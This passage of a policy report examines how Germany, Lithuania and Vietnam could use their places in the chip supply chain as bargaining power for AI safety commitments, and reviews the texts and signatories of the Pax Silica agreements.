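In a position paper on microelectronics, the previous German government's research and economics ministries (BMBF and BMWK) recommended building on the strengths that make Europe indispensable to the global chip industry, in order to improve Europe's geopolitical bargaining power. Zeiss and Trumpf are such strengths, but having them in Germany doesn't give Berlin the legal means to use them as leverage.

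Germany licenses exports of sensitive goods to countries outside the EU, but Zeiss and Trumpf deliver to ASML in the Netherlands, inside the single market. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) requires licences within the Union only for a short list of especially sensitive items. A member state can require one for other goods bound for a country outside the EU, but only if no one will process them further on the way. That exception doesn't seem to apply here, because ASML builds Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers into a machine.

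The EU treaties also let a government restrict trade with other members for reasons of public security. To use this exception, the German government would have to persuade judges that the country's security required withholding parts from a Dutch company to extract a promise about AI from someone else. It might succeed if the danger from AI were obvious and immediate, but I doubt it.

The Dutch government has an easier route because it licenses the finished machines. The EU maintains a common list of controlled goods, and a separate law has allowed it since the end of 2023 to restrict exports in response to economic coercion by another country. That law is defensive, so it would help Germany more in resisting American or Chinese pressure than in winning safety commitments.

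The United States has the most experience restricting sales of chip technology. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials wanted Germany to join the export controls that the Netherlands and Japan had already adopted, with Zeiss and Trumpf in mind. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department told the German-owned Siemens EDA to stop selling its chip design software to China without a licence. Most of that software comes from an American company that Siemens bought. Siemens restricted Chinese customers' access, then restored it in July when Washington lifted the order as part of a trade deal with Beijing. The German government had no part in either decision. Zeiss and Trumpf are much less American than Siemens EDA, but their parts are useful only inside a machine that contains American technology.

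A German embargo would also hurt the neighbouring Netherlands before the country it was meant to pressure. Zeiss earned about €4 billion from its semiconductor business in its 2023/24 financial year, or roughly €340 million a month, including optics for older machines. ASML, with EUV sales of €1.7 billion a month, would lose about five times as much if Zeiss stopped supplying mirrors, well before any American or Chinese chipmaker ran short of machines.

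The table applies the five questions to both of Germany's positions. Apart from the wafer share, the entries are judgements.

| | Dresden plant | Zeiss and Trumpf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | About 0.4% of wafer capacity at full output | All the mirrors and drive lasers for commercial EUV machines |
| Time for a substitute | A year or two, since other plants make similar chips | Many years |
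| Who can stop deliveries | Berlin for exports outside the EU; Washington where its rules apply | The Hague for finished machines; Washington for many sales; Berlin only with difficulty |
| Cost of stopping | High for German carmakers | Moderate for the two firms, very high for ASML |
| Is the work at home? | Yes, but TSMC controls the process | Yes |

Germany can therefore use its strong position mainly by acting with the Netherlands. If both governments wanted an inspection right or a testing commitment, the Dutch could supply the legal power and the Germans could make sure that no one in Germany helped ASML's customers evade it. Washington would also find it harder to punish a joint request than one from the Netherlands alone. A joint request would still face all the problems of using ASML's position, starting with the American parts in its machines.

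### Joining Pax Silica

In June 2026 Germany joined Pax Silica, whose declaration is political and non-binding. The US State Department announced its entry on 23 June, along with those of the Netherlands, Greece and the EU, according to ABC Color's *UE, Alemania y Países Bajos se suman a iniciativa de EE.UU* (2026). Two days later, at a summit in Washington, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said further signatures that week would bring the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

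Germany doesn't appear to have published its reasons for signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the EU's reasons as safer supply chains, better coordination with allies and new business for European firms. Germany's reasons were probably similar, given how much its industry depends on imported chips.

On the day of the announcement, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, told German industrialists that supplies of critical raw materials, unpredictable tariffs and European access to leading AI models had become questions of foreign policy (Wadephul, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Auswärtigen, Johann Wadephul, beim Tag der Industrie*). He didn't mention Pax Silica or AI safety.

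The worry about access came soon after the US Commerce Department, earlier that month, forced the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A State Department representative saw no conflict between that order and Pax Silica. Wadephul may well have had the order in mind, and if so, Germany would be likely to use any bargaining power it has to get access to models, much as Chatham House and Leicht advise middle powers to do.

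France opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. French officials called it an attempt to "colonise" Europe and said it contradicted the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France denied that it alone had held up the Commission's mandate to join. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that France and several other states wanted to know who would run the group and whether membership would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and the screening of foreign investment. The Commission replied that the declaration was not a treaty and would not affect the EU's own decisions.

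The member states' ambassadors approved the mandate on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission presented its technology sovereignty package, including the second Chips Act, the same day.

France had a point about export controls, because Germany and the Netherlands get their leverage from them. A government that promised to follow Washington's controls would give up the right to decide when to withhold its own products. A non-binding declaration doesn't go that far, but it may make an independent German or Dutch decision more awkward. The opposite risk is that Europe never acts together. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy already reduces the continent's bargaining power, and suggests that Washington finds a divided Europe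 easier to manage. Germany signed separately as well as through the EU, which did little to make Europe look more united.

Germany did not sign the group's second text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 on the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. There were still ten on 3 December, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). None of the nine parties that joined in June signed, so Germany's absence may reflect whom Washington approached first more than any German objection.

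### What Berlin has asked for on AI safety

There is no sign that Germany has asked for a safety commitment in return for chips, chip parts or its signature on Pax Silica. Its ministers do talk about responsible AI abroad. The digital ministry, the BMDS, told an American audience that responsible development depended on clear rules and public confidence, but that the two countries would not agree on every regulatory detail. heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* reports that Germany and Canada signed a declaration of intent in February 2026 that covers "ethical AI" alongside infrastructure and economic cooperation. That is the closest German technology diplomacy has come to linking chips and AI safety, and ethical AI is a much looser idea than testing or limiting powerful models.

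At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, however, Germany and France called for a twelve-month delay to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or credit decisions. These rules are separate from those for the most powerful general-purpose models, but the proposal suggests that the German government worries more about burdens on its companies than about gaps in the law.

Germany also lacks an obvious body to carry out a safety agreement. It takes part in the international network of testing institutes only through the EU, whereas France also has its own seat. The German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security mainly researches dependable AI for uses such as aviation and transport, and the Federal Office for Information Security advises on attacks against AI systems. Neither tests frontier models before and after release, as Britain's AI Security Institute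 does. If the United States or China offered Germany the right to inspect a frontier developer, Germany would probably have to rely on inspectors from the EU or Britain.

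## Lithuania and Vietnam: entering through lasers, packaging and assembly

Lithuania and Vietnam are both trying to enter the chip industry through the steps after fabrication. Lithuania makes lasers that could drill the glass in future chip packages. Vietnam assembles and tests chips, which means cutting up the finished wafer, connecting each chip to its package and checking that it works. Neither country makes anything as hard to replace as Zeiss's mirrors, and the AI industry would hardly slow down if either stopped work. Both also have to deal with China while they court American and Taiwanese chip firms, and Lithuania has already suffered for its choice.

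### Lithuania's quarrel with China

In 2021 Lithuania left the forum in which China met the governments of Central and Eastern Europe, and allowed Taiwan to open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. Taiwan's offices elsewhere usually have "Taipei" in their names, because China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and objects to anything that suggests a separate state. China then downgraded its representation in Lithuania from an ambassador to a chargé d'affaires, a more junior head of mission.

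In December 2021 China's customs system stopped accepting Lithuanian goods. This did little direct damage because China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so Beijing also pressured foreign companies. Reuters reported that month that China had asked Continental, a German maker of car parts, to stop using components from Lithuania. Lithuanian factories sell a lot to German industry, which made this a much more serious threat than the loss of the Chinese market.

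By Hirschman's reasoning, Lithuania should have been hard to coerce because it could easily do without Chinese buyers. China applied more effective pressure through its far larger trade with Germany. The EU took the case to the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended it two years later and then let it lapse. The European Commission had more success with the EU's law against economic coercion, which it proposed in the month of the customs block.

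Taiwan tried to make up for some of the losses. *Taiwan steps up capital involvement in Lithuania's high-tech sector* (Hyndle-Hussein, 2023) describes six cooperation agreements from October 2021, a $200 million investment fund for Central and Eastern Europe and a $1 billion loan fund for joint projects with Lithuania. The investment fund put €3.5 million into Litilit, which makes femtosecond lasers, whose pulses last less than a trillionth of a second. Taiwanese direct investment has grown considerably since 2021, but the total remains modest, according to *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

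### The chip plant that Teltonika planned

The most ambitious agreement came in January 2023, when Teltonika, a Lithuanian maker of routers, trackers and other connected devices, signed a contract with Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), the public laboratory that helped create TSMC. Of the contract's €14 million, Taiwan's foreign ministry paid €10 million and Teltonika €4 million, according to Lithuania.lt's *Lithuania’s Teltonika signs an Agreement with Taiwanese Partners on Semiconductor Technologies*. Teltonika would get licences for ITRI's chipmaking technology, as well as planning help and training for its engineers.

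Teltonika wanted to build a technology park in Vilnius with a research centre, an assembly plant and a chip factory, and to start making chips in 2027. Hyndle-Hussein puts the cost of the park at about €4 billion over ten years, so the contract with ITRI covered about 0.35% of that. The company had not announced how it would pay for the rest. Hyndle-Hussein expected the chips to suit Teltonika's own devices rather than compete with the most advanced processors.

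In November 2024 Teltonika announced it was stopping the project. It could not get enough electricity connected in time, and it blamed officials for the delays. Even if the company resumes the project, it could hardly produce chips in 2027. Lithuania got licences and some trained engineers out of the agreement. This is a small amount of capability diffusion, and it concerns chips that have little to do with powerful AI.

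Taiwan expected political support in return for its money, but nothing related to AI. The head of its Vilnius office and its foreign minister both said the cooperation would have been impossible without Lithuania's support for Taiwanese democracy. The head of the office added that he saw no chance of Taiwan transferring its chip technology to another country. Even a chip partnership involving small sums can evidently carry a political condition, at least an informal one.

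### What a laser does to glass

Lithuania's lasers are a better reason to take it seriously. Light Conversion, Ekspla and several smaller firms have for decades sold ultrashort-pulse lasers to laboratories and equipment makers worldwide, and the chip industry has recently found a new use for them.

In an AI accelerator, the thin layer of silicon wiring under the processor and memory sits on a larger board, called a substrate, which brings in power and connects the package to the server. Most substrates have a core of resin reinforced with glass fibre. This material expands more than silicon when heated, so a large package can warp and break some of its connections. The problem gets worse as designers put more chips into each package. A core of solid glass is flatter and stiffer, and manufacturers can choose a glass that expands about as much as silicon.

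A glass core needs many thousands of holes so that power and signals can pass from one side to the other. Manufacturers fill these holes, called through-glass vias, with copper. Each is typically a few tens of micrometres wide, narrower than a human hair. A mechanical drill would crack the glass, so one common method uses a laser.

1. An ultrashort pulse alters the structure of the glass along a thin line through the sheet. The pulse ends before much heat can spread, so the glass around the line stays intact.
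2. A chemical bath dissolves the altered glass much faster than the rest, which opens a smooth hole.
3. The manufacturer coats the walls of the hole with a thin layer of metal and then fills it with copper.

Speed matters a great deal in the first step. If a panel needs a million holes, a laser that treats 1,000 spots a second would take about 17 minutes, while one that treats 5,000 would take a little over three. A laboratory laser that drills excellent holes slowly isn't much use to a factory, and Lithuanian firms would need help from chip manufacturers to learn which compromises between quality and speed a production line can accept.

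The Lithuanian state research centre FTMC also has a process, called SSAIL, for putting copper wiring on glass. Copper sticks poorly to glass, so a laser first treats the lines where the wiring should go. Copper then grows only on those lines in a bath, which avoids some of the steps in ordinary circuit printing.

Other countries can also do this work. The German firm LPKF sells its own system for making holes in glass with a laser and a chemical bath, and Trumpf, the maker of the EUV laser, has been working on glass packaging. Manufacturers are still bringing glass substrates into volume production. Lithuania has a chance to become a good supplier for a step that may become important, but that would fall well short of controlling a chokepoint.

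### The memorandum of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, at a chip industry fair in Taipei, ITRI and two Taiwanese trade associations signed a memorandum with FTMC and the Lithuanian Laser Association. They want private companies to jointly develop machines for advanced packaging that combine Lithuanian lasers with Taiwanese imaging and precision scanning (Chang and Shih, *Taiwan, Lithuania sign pact on advanced packaging for next-gen chips*, 2026). The funding is for seminars, exchanges and introductions between firms, and FTMC also expects joint research.

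The memorandum is worth €5.6 million over two years, but accounts differ on who pays. Chang and Shih, citing ITRI, say the two governments will fund it jointly, and TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan and Lithuania Sign Laser-Chip Cooperation Deal* also describes a joint investment. According to FTMC's *Lithuania Strengthens Cooperation with Taiwan in the Semiconductor Sector* (2026), Taiwan will allocate the whole sum. Both ITRI and FTMC signed the memorandum, so neither account is obviously more reliable. Taiwan may be providing the cash while Lithuania counts staff and laboratories as its share. Taiwan also paid most of the Teltonika contract, which makes FTMC's version somewhat more plausible.

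Whoever pays, the funding is only €2.8 million a year, and the total is about a thousandth of Germany's subsidy for the Dresden plant. FTMC hopes to buy research equipment, learn what chipmakers need and sell them its methods.

None of the signatories described any condition on how buyers may use the machines. Making AI accelerators requires advanced packaging, so such a condition would make more sense here than it would have in Teltonika's case. A research memorandum would be a strange place to regulate AI developers, but the partners could agree early on which countries may buy the finished machines. That would be harder once several companies owned parts of the technology.

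Lithuania is also working through the EU. It joined the European Chip Coalition in September 2025 and has set up a national centre to give firms and researchers access to chip infrastructure, according to *Lithuania signs strategic EU declaration to strengthen the semiconductor industry* (Ministry of the Economy and Innovation, 2025). The ministry said it hoped for EU funding, investment and exports.

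### Pax Silica and the attempt to repair ties with Beijing

Lithuania has moved towards Pax Silica but has not joined. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Taurimas Valys, attended the group's second summit in Washington and signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which does not confer membership. The American think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration in August and 35 of the AI statement. In Washington Valys offered Lithuania's lasers to the American chip industry association and discussed safe and trustworthy AI with the developer xAI, according to the Lithuanian foreign ministry's *Vice-Minister Valys and leaders of the U.S. technology and finance sectors*. The ministry mentions no commitment from the xAI conversation.

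On 28 August officials proposed that the government join the Declaration itself. Their note, Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybės kanceliarija's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), gives these reasons:

- closer cooperation with the United States on economic security and advanced technology
- more appeal to investors and fewer risks for business
- stronger national and economic security
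- an easier way into the supply chains for chips and other critical technologies, building on the country's lasers and photonics (the technology of using light)

AI safety is not among them. Five ministries had already agreed on the text, so the omission was probably not one official's oversight. Lithuania's government seems to have thought of Pax Silica as a matter of trade and security from the start, much as Germany's did.

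In mid-September Foreign Minister Kęstutis Budrys signed a critical minerals framework with the United States, under which the two governments are to choose priority projects and raise money for them within six months, according to IANS's *US, Lithuania sign critical minerals pact* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reports that he also said Lithuania planned to join Pax Silica. By late November it had still not joined.

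Meanwhile the government had been trying to restore normal relations with China. Lithuania had declined to accredit new Chinese diplomats, and from May 2025 none remained in the country. In June 2026, as a three-party coalition under Mindaugas Sinkevičius prepared to take office, Lithuania agreed to let China open a chargé d'affaires office, according to LRT's *‘A bow to China’* (2026). By the end of that month its leaders wanted to normalise relations within six months, Samoškaitė reports in *Why Lithuania’s China reset may be harder than for other countries* (2026).

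On 24 September, less than three weeks after the laser memorandum, the foreign ministry gave Taiwan's representative in Vilnius, Constance Wang, an informal document asking for a new office name by 1 October. In return, the ministry offered an investment agreement, talks on avoiding double taxation and possibly a special envoy for Taiwan. Taiwan refused. Chinese and Lithuanian officials met in Vilnius on 12 November and agreed to keep talking, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says talks pave way to restore diplomatic representation* (2026).

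The dispute was still open in early December. President Gitanas Nausėda and Sinkevičius had said that Lithuania could act alone if Taiwan kept refusing, and the foreign minister could revoke the office's accreditation by order. The president's foreign policy adviser, Asta Skaisgirytė, said that Lithuania did not want to close the office (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026). Wang confirmed that Lithuania would not sign an economic cooperation plan without the new name, and warned that revoking the office's status would halt joint projects (Daily Baltic, *Taiwan says revoking Vilnius office status would halt joint projects*, 2026). These would presumably include the laser memorandum.

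The evidence that China's pressure eventually worked is mixed. Lithuania kept the name through five years of bad relations, and a change of government was a major reason for the new policy. There is also no sign that the government has held back from Pax Silica to please Beijing, and the delay may be ordinary procedure. Kazakhstan and Singapore belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded, so a country can join both.

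The episode does show how exposed a small country's chip partnerships are to diplomatic disputes. If Lithuania and Taiwan had written a safety condition into the laser project, that condition would now depend on the dispute over the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius.

### Vietnam's strategy and the foreign plants

Vietnam has a larger place in the chip industry than Lithuania, but foreign companies do most of the chip work there. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Vietnam had about 1% of the world's assembly, test and packaging capacity in 2022 and would have 8% to 9% by 2032.

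The government approved a national chip strategy in September 2024, with targets in three stages.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design companies | At least 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Fabrication plants | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Packaging and test plants | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Yearly revenue | Over $25 billion | Over $50 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Share of value added in Vietnam | 10–15% | 15–20% | 20–25% |

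The last row matters most for leverage. If the industry reaches $25 billion in 2030 and Vietnam adds 10% to 15% of the value, about $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion will come from work in the country and the rest from imported wafers, materials and designs. The strategy also calls for 50,000 trained engineers and other graduates by 2030. This workforce may be more lasting than any plant, because engineers can move on to harder work.

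Intel's largest assembly and test site is in Ho Chi Minh City. It opened in 2010, and the company has invested about $1.5 billion there. Amkor, an American packaging company, opened a plant in the northern province of Bac Ninh in 2023 and plans to invest $1.6 billion by 2035. South Korea's Hana Micron packages older kinds of memory chips in the north, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes package substrates there.

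Vietnam has had trouble with electricity too. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Intel had shelved an expansion that would have nearly doubled its operations in the country, partly over worries about power supply and bureaucracy. In 2025, however, Intel decided to cut costs by closing its assembly and test operations in Costa Rica and moving the work to Vietnam and Malaysia.

Only the state-backed fabrication plant is really Vietnam's own. In March 2025 the government approved a plan for a first plant costing about $500 million and offered to cover up to 30% of that. Viettel, a telecommunications group owned by the defence ministry, began construction at Hoa Lac, near Hanoi, in January 2026 and aims to start trial production by the end of 2027. The plant will make mature chips, reportedly at around 32 nanometres, for uses such as telecommunications, cars and defence. It costs about a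 twentieth as much as the Dresden plant, which will make more advanced chips.

Viettel's plant will add almost nothing to the world's supply of AI compute. It could give Vietnam some security if foreign suppliers cut the country off. Engineers who learn to run the plant will also understand fabrication better than people who have only assembled chips. Viettel's military connection may make foreign equipment suppliers, and the governments that license them, more careful about later stages.

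### Between Washington and Beijing

Vietnam has chip and technology ties with both the United States and China. In September 2023 it raised relations with the United States to its highest diplomatic level, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on semiconductors. Nvidia agreed in December 2024 to set up an AI research centre in Vietnam, and FPT, the country's largest IT company, has announced a $200 million project to build data centres with Nvidia's chips. But Vietnamese factories depend heavily on components from China, many Chinese electronics manufacturers have plants in the country, and Huawei and ZTE won contracts for its 5G networks in 2025.

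American export rules reflect this position. The Commerce Department has long placed Vietnam in country group D:1, for countries that raise national security concerns, and in D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Since late 2023, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI accelerators to D:1 countries, partly because buyers in Southeast Asia might pass them on to China. This requirement is much milder than the near-ban that China faces, as FPT's plans suggest, but it makes supply less certain. Germany and Lithuania are in neither group.

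The clearest sign of a change in 2026 came in February, when President Trump told Vietnam's leader, To Lam, that the United States would take Vietnam off these lists, according to the Vietnamese government. The change takes effect only when the Commerce Department publishes a rule amending the country groups, so the treatment of a particular shipment depends on Vietnam's current entry in them. The promise suggests that Washington was willing to grant access to chips as part of wider dealings. If so, removing Vietnam from D:1 would have been a natural moment to ask for promises on security or reporting in its data centres, and that opportunity is largely gone once the change is made.

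Vietnam has not joined Pax Silica and was not an observer in late November 2026, although the Philippines and Singapore had both signed. This fits its foreign policy of not siding with one country against another. Pax Silica implicitly aims to reduce reliance on China, which is Vietnam's neighbour and its main source of industrial parts.

Vietnam's position on WAICO is less clear. It has often joined bodies in which China is prominent when membership has few drawbacks. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and became a BRICS partner country in 2025. Joining both WAICO and Pax Silica, or neither, would fit its usual policy better than choosing one. This might help safety coordination, since a rule that covers both blocs will need some countries that both are willing to deal with. Vietnam would be a more credible go-between if it had its own AI testing institute,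 but it is not a member of the international network of such institutes.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, with longer deadlines for systems already in use. An earlier law on the digital technology industry, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with incentives for chips and other technology.

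The AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers classify their own systems. Before anyone uses a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the required standards, and for some systems an approved outside body must do so. Providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life, keep records and make sure that people can oversee it. Providers and users must report serious incidents, and the authorities can order a provider to suspend or withdraw a system. The law also has rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI and on labelling some AI-generated content.

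These safety duties make Vietnam's law stricter on paper than the voluntary guidance many richer countries rely on. But they depend on how people use a system and what harm that use could do. A company that trained a very powerful model in a Vietnamese data centre and used it only internally might face few of them. The law would therefore do more to protect hospital patients and bank customers than to support an international agreement on frontier AI.

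The EU AI Act applies in Lithuania and already binds developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If chip partnerships brought large data centres to both countries, Vietnam would have to add such rules, which would be easier before the data centres arrived.

### What each could withhold

The table applies the five questions to both countries. Vietnam's capacity figures come from the 2024 estimate, and the other entries are judgements.

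| | Lithuania | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Main products | Ultrashort-pulse lasers; laser methods for glass | Assembly and testing of chips |
| Share of world supply | Strong in laboratory lasers, small in chipmaking equipment | About 1% of capacity in 2022, perhaps 8–9% in 2032 |
| Time for a substitute | Months to a year or so, with German and other suppliers available | Several months to a year, mostly in Malaysia |
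| Who can stop exports | Vilnius, for sales outside the EU | Hanoi can close a plant; Washington governs the American owners |
| Cost of stopping | High for a few firms, low for the country | Very high |
| Is the work at home? | Yes | Yes, but foreign firms own most of it |

As with ASML's machines, an embargo on Lithuania's lasers would mostly affect firms planning to expand, and they could buy from a German supplier instead. The effect today would be slight because glass packaging is so new. If Taiwanese factories came to rely on Lithuanian lasers in the 2030s, an embargo might delay new packaging lines by a few months, and each line would need time to adjust to another laser.

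Assembly is different because every chip has to go through it. Suppose Intel needed nine months to move the work from Vietnam to its other plants and had two months of finished chips in stock. The harm window would then be seven months. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest that customers would feel a Vietnamese stoppage sooner, and probably for longer, than a Lithuanian one. The shortage would mostly affect personal computers and ordinary servers. AI servers also need a general-purpose processor, and many use Intel's, but AMD and Nvidia make alternatives, and AI accelerators are packaged mainly in Taiwan.

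Vietnam could hardly risk using its chip plants to pressure the United States. The United States imported about $137 billion of goods from Vietnam in 2024, equal to well over a quarter of the Vietnamese economy, so even mild retaliation would cost Vietnam far more than the plants are worth. Closing an American company's factory would also frighten off the foreign investors its national strategy depends on.

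Tungsten would be a less reckless choice. Chip plants use a tungsten gas to fill tiny electrical contacts, and Vietnam is one of the largest producers of the metal outside China, with about 4% of world mine output. A Vietnamese company owns the main mine, so the government could act without closing a foreign plant. But chipmakers use little tungsten and can store it cheaply, so a few months of stock would prevent most of the harm.

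Vietnam's plants could be more useful as a source of information. The tracking scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* would need reliable counts from the companies that test and package AI chips. If Amkor or Intel began packaging AI chips in Vietnam, inspectors would need Hanoi's consent to check those counts. Vietnam would give up little by consenting, and it could ask for easier access to chips in return.

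## What the chip agreements commit their signatories to

A country can turn its place in the chip supply chain into a safety commitment only through an agreement that includes one, and so far hardly any do. The United States and its partners have signed three texts under the name Pax Silica, which include promises about access to technology, investment and protection against theft, but none about testing powerful AI, reporting accidents or limiting what companies build. The main safety text of late 2026, the Paris Call, includes several of these safety promises but doesn't mention chips.

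### How to read an agreement

How firmly an agreement binds a country depends on who signed it, which verbs they chose, what money comes with it and who checks.

An agreement commits only the parties its signatories can speak for. Research centres and trade associations signed Lithuania's laser memorandum with Taiwan, so neither government would break it by refusing an export licence for the machines.

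International courts decide whether a document is binding by looking at whether the parties meant to take on legal obligations, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting of foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain. Governments that want obligations usually write "shall" and add rules on when the text enters into force. To avoid obligations, they write "intend", "seek" or "will endeavour", and "support" or "recognise" commits them to even less. "Commit" usually marks a political promise, and a government that breaks one loses some credibility but won't end up in court.

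A sentence in an agreement binds its signatories only if someone can describe what they would have to do to break it.

Officials often announce funding long before they have it. The US State Department can announce that it intends to spend a sum, but Congress must appropriate the money and the department must then award it.

Finally, a firm commitment needs someone who can notice a breach and respond. The subsidy for TSMC's Dresden plant is a good example. The European Commission approved it on conditions, such as priority for European orders in a crisis, and can order Germany to recover aid that a company misuses. Pax Silica has no similar conditions or means of enforcement.

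### The Pax Silica Declaration

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the text that the first signatories adopted in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text is about a page long, and in most of it the signatories "affirm", "believe", "encourage" or "seek".

The signatories' most concrete promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which runs from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to the models. They didn't define a trusted partner or specify a quantity of chips or a date. If Washington refused a member an export licence, it could say that it had tried to provide access, or that it didn't trust the buyer.

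Members saw an example of this in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, even though the Declaration lists frontier models as a technology for partnership.

The signatories also "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, including export controls and foreign investment screening. Each government keeps its own rules and none promises to adopt Washington's, but this clause matters most for the leverage of suppliers such as the Netherlands.

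The signatories address safety in only half a sentence, where they recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity. They do not commit to testing, incident reporting or limits. They use "trusted" several times to refer to who owns or supplies a technology, so a data centre built by the right companies would count as trusted even if its models were dangerous.

The text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has also become milder. The version that Lithuania's government published in September 2026, while it was considering joining, omits a paragraph about President Trump's call for American economic leadership and softens several phrases.

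| December 2025 | Lithuania's version, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| "coordinating the enforcement" of protection policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of protection policies |
| Control "by countries or entities of concern" | Control, with no mention of by whom |
| Build and deploy "only trusted information networks" | Build and deploy "trusted information networks" |

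The loss of "only" is probably the most important change. A government that promised to build only trusted networks would have trouble explaining a contract with Huawei, but without that word it can build untrusted networks as well. Vietnam, where Huawei and ZTE won 5G contracts in 2025, could sign the later version without contradicting itself. Anyone judging a country's membership should therefore check which version it signed.

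Very little money has followed so far. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, alongside private and sovereign wealth money. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The full amount would be less than a twentieth of Germany's subsidy for the Dresden plant.

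Nobody checks whether members do what they signed. The nearest thing to oversight is a U.S. Senate committee's request that the State Department produce a strategy covering Pax Silica. The request appears in explanatory material and may not bind the department.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, finds few tangible results from the group, chiefly a training scheme with Stanford University and a cargo-checking pilot in Panama. Bean still thinks Pax Silica is the best-placed group to keep American technology ahead, but wants investment deals before its first anniversary in December 2026.

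The Elcano Royal Institute calls the Declaration a statement of intent that introduces no new chip policy. The United States already had export controls, subsidies and bilateral pacts with most of the important suppliers. It had also run similar coalitions before, such as the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration launched in 2022 (Atlantic Council, *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*). Members will get advanced chips only if the Commerce Department allows the sale, which it could also do for non-members.

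### Who has signed

Accounts differ on which governments took part in the first signing of Pax Silica in December 2025. NE Global includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* names only seven signatories (the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore) and lists the Netherlands and the UAE as attending without signing. The shorter list is almost certainly right, because the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, counts Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth signatories, and the Netherlands joined only in June 2026.

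India signed in February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. It also signed the US-India AI Opportunity Partnership, a bilateral text whose name the wider June statement reused. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees a reversal in how Washington treated India. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the middle tier of its AI Diffusion Rule, so Indian buyers needed a licence for advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and nine months later offered India access to the full stack.

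This suggests that India's gain came mostly from the end of the rule, and that the partnership confirmed that gain. A different administration could bring back licences without breaking anything the two governments signed. The offer India received also had no safety condition, although it was made at a summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park with discussions of AI safety.

The largest group joined in June 2026, when nine or ten parties (sources differ) signed in one week, including Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Kazakhstan and the EU. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, while ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. The two totals match if Taiwan is not a signatory, which seems to be the case. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates, Taiwan endorsed the principles in a joint statement with Washington on 27 January 2026 but remained a guest.

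Canada, the EU and the OECD also attended the first summit as guests. The EU has since signed, but Canada has not, and Bean lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the group. Lithuania had not joined by late November 2026, though its government planned to.

The group includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, three of the four places with the strongest positions in the supply chain, and has close ties with the fourth, Taiwan. If these governments wanted to ask for safety commitments together, they would already have a place to meet. But the United States would chair the meetings, and it is one of the two governments whose commitments they would most need.

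### The June statement and the EU AI Act

At the June summit, 35 governments and other parties signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (full text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The signatories support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, will explore exporting their technology together, and intend to help industry build data centres and widen access to compute.

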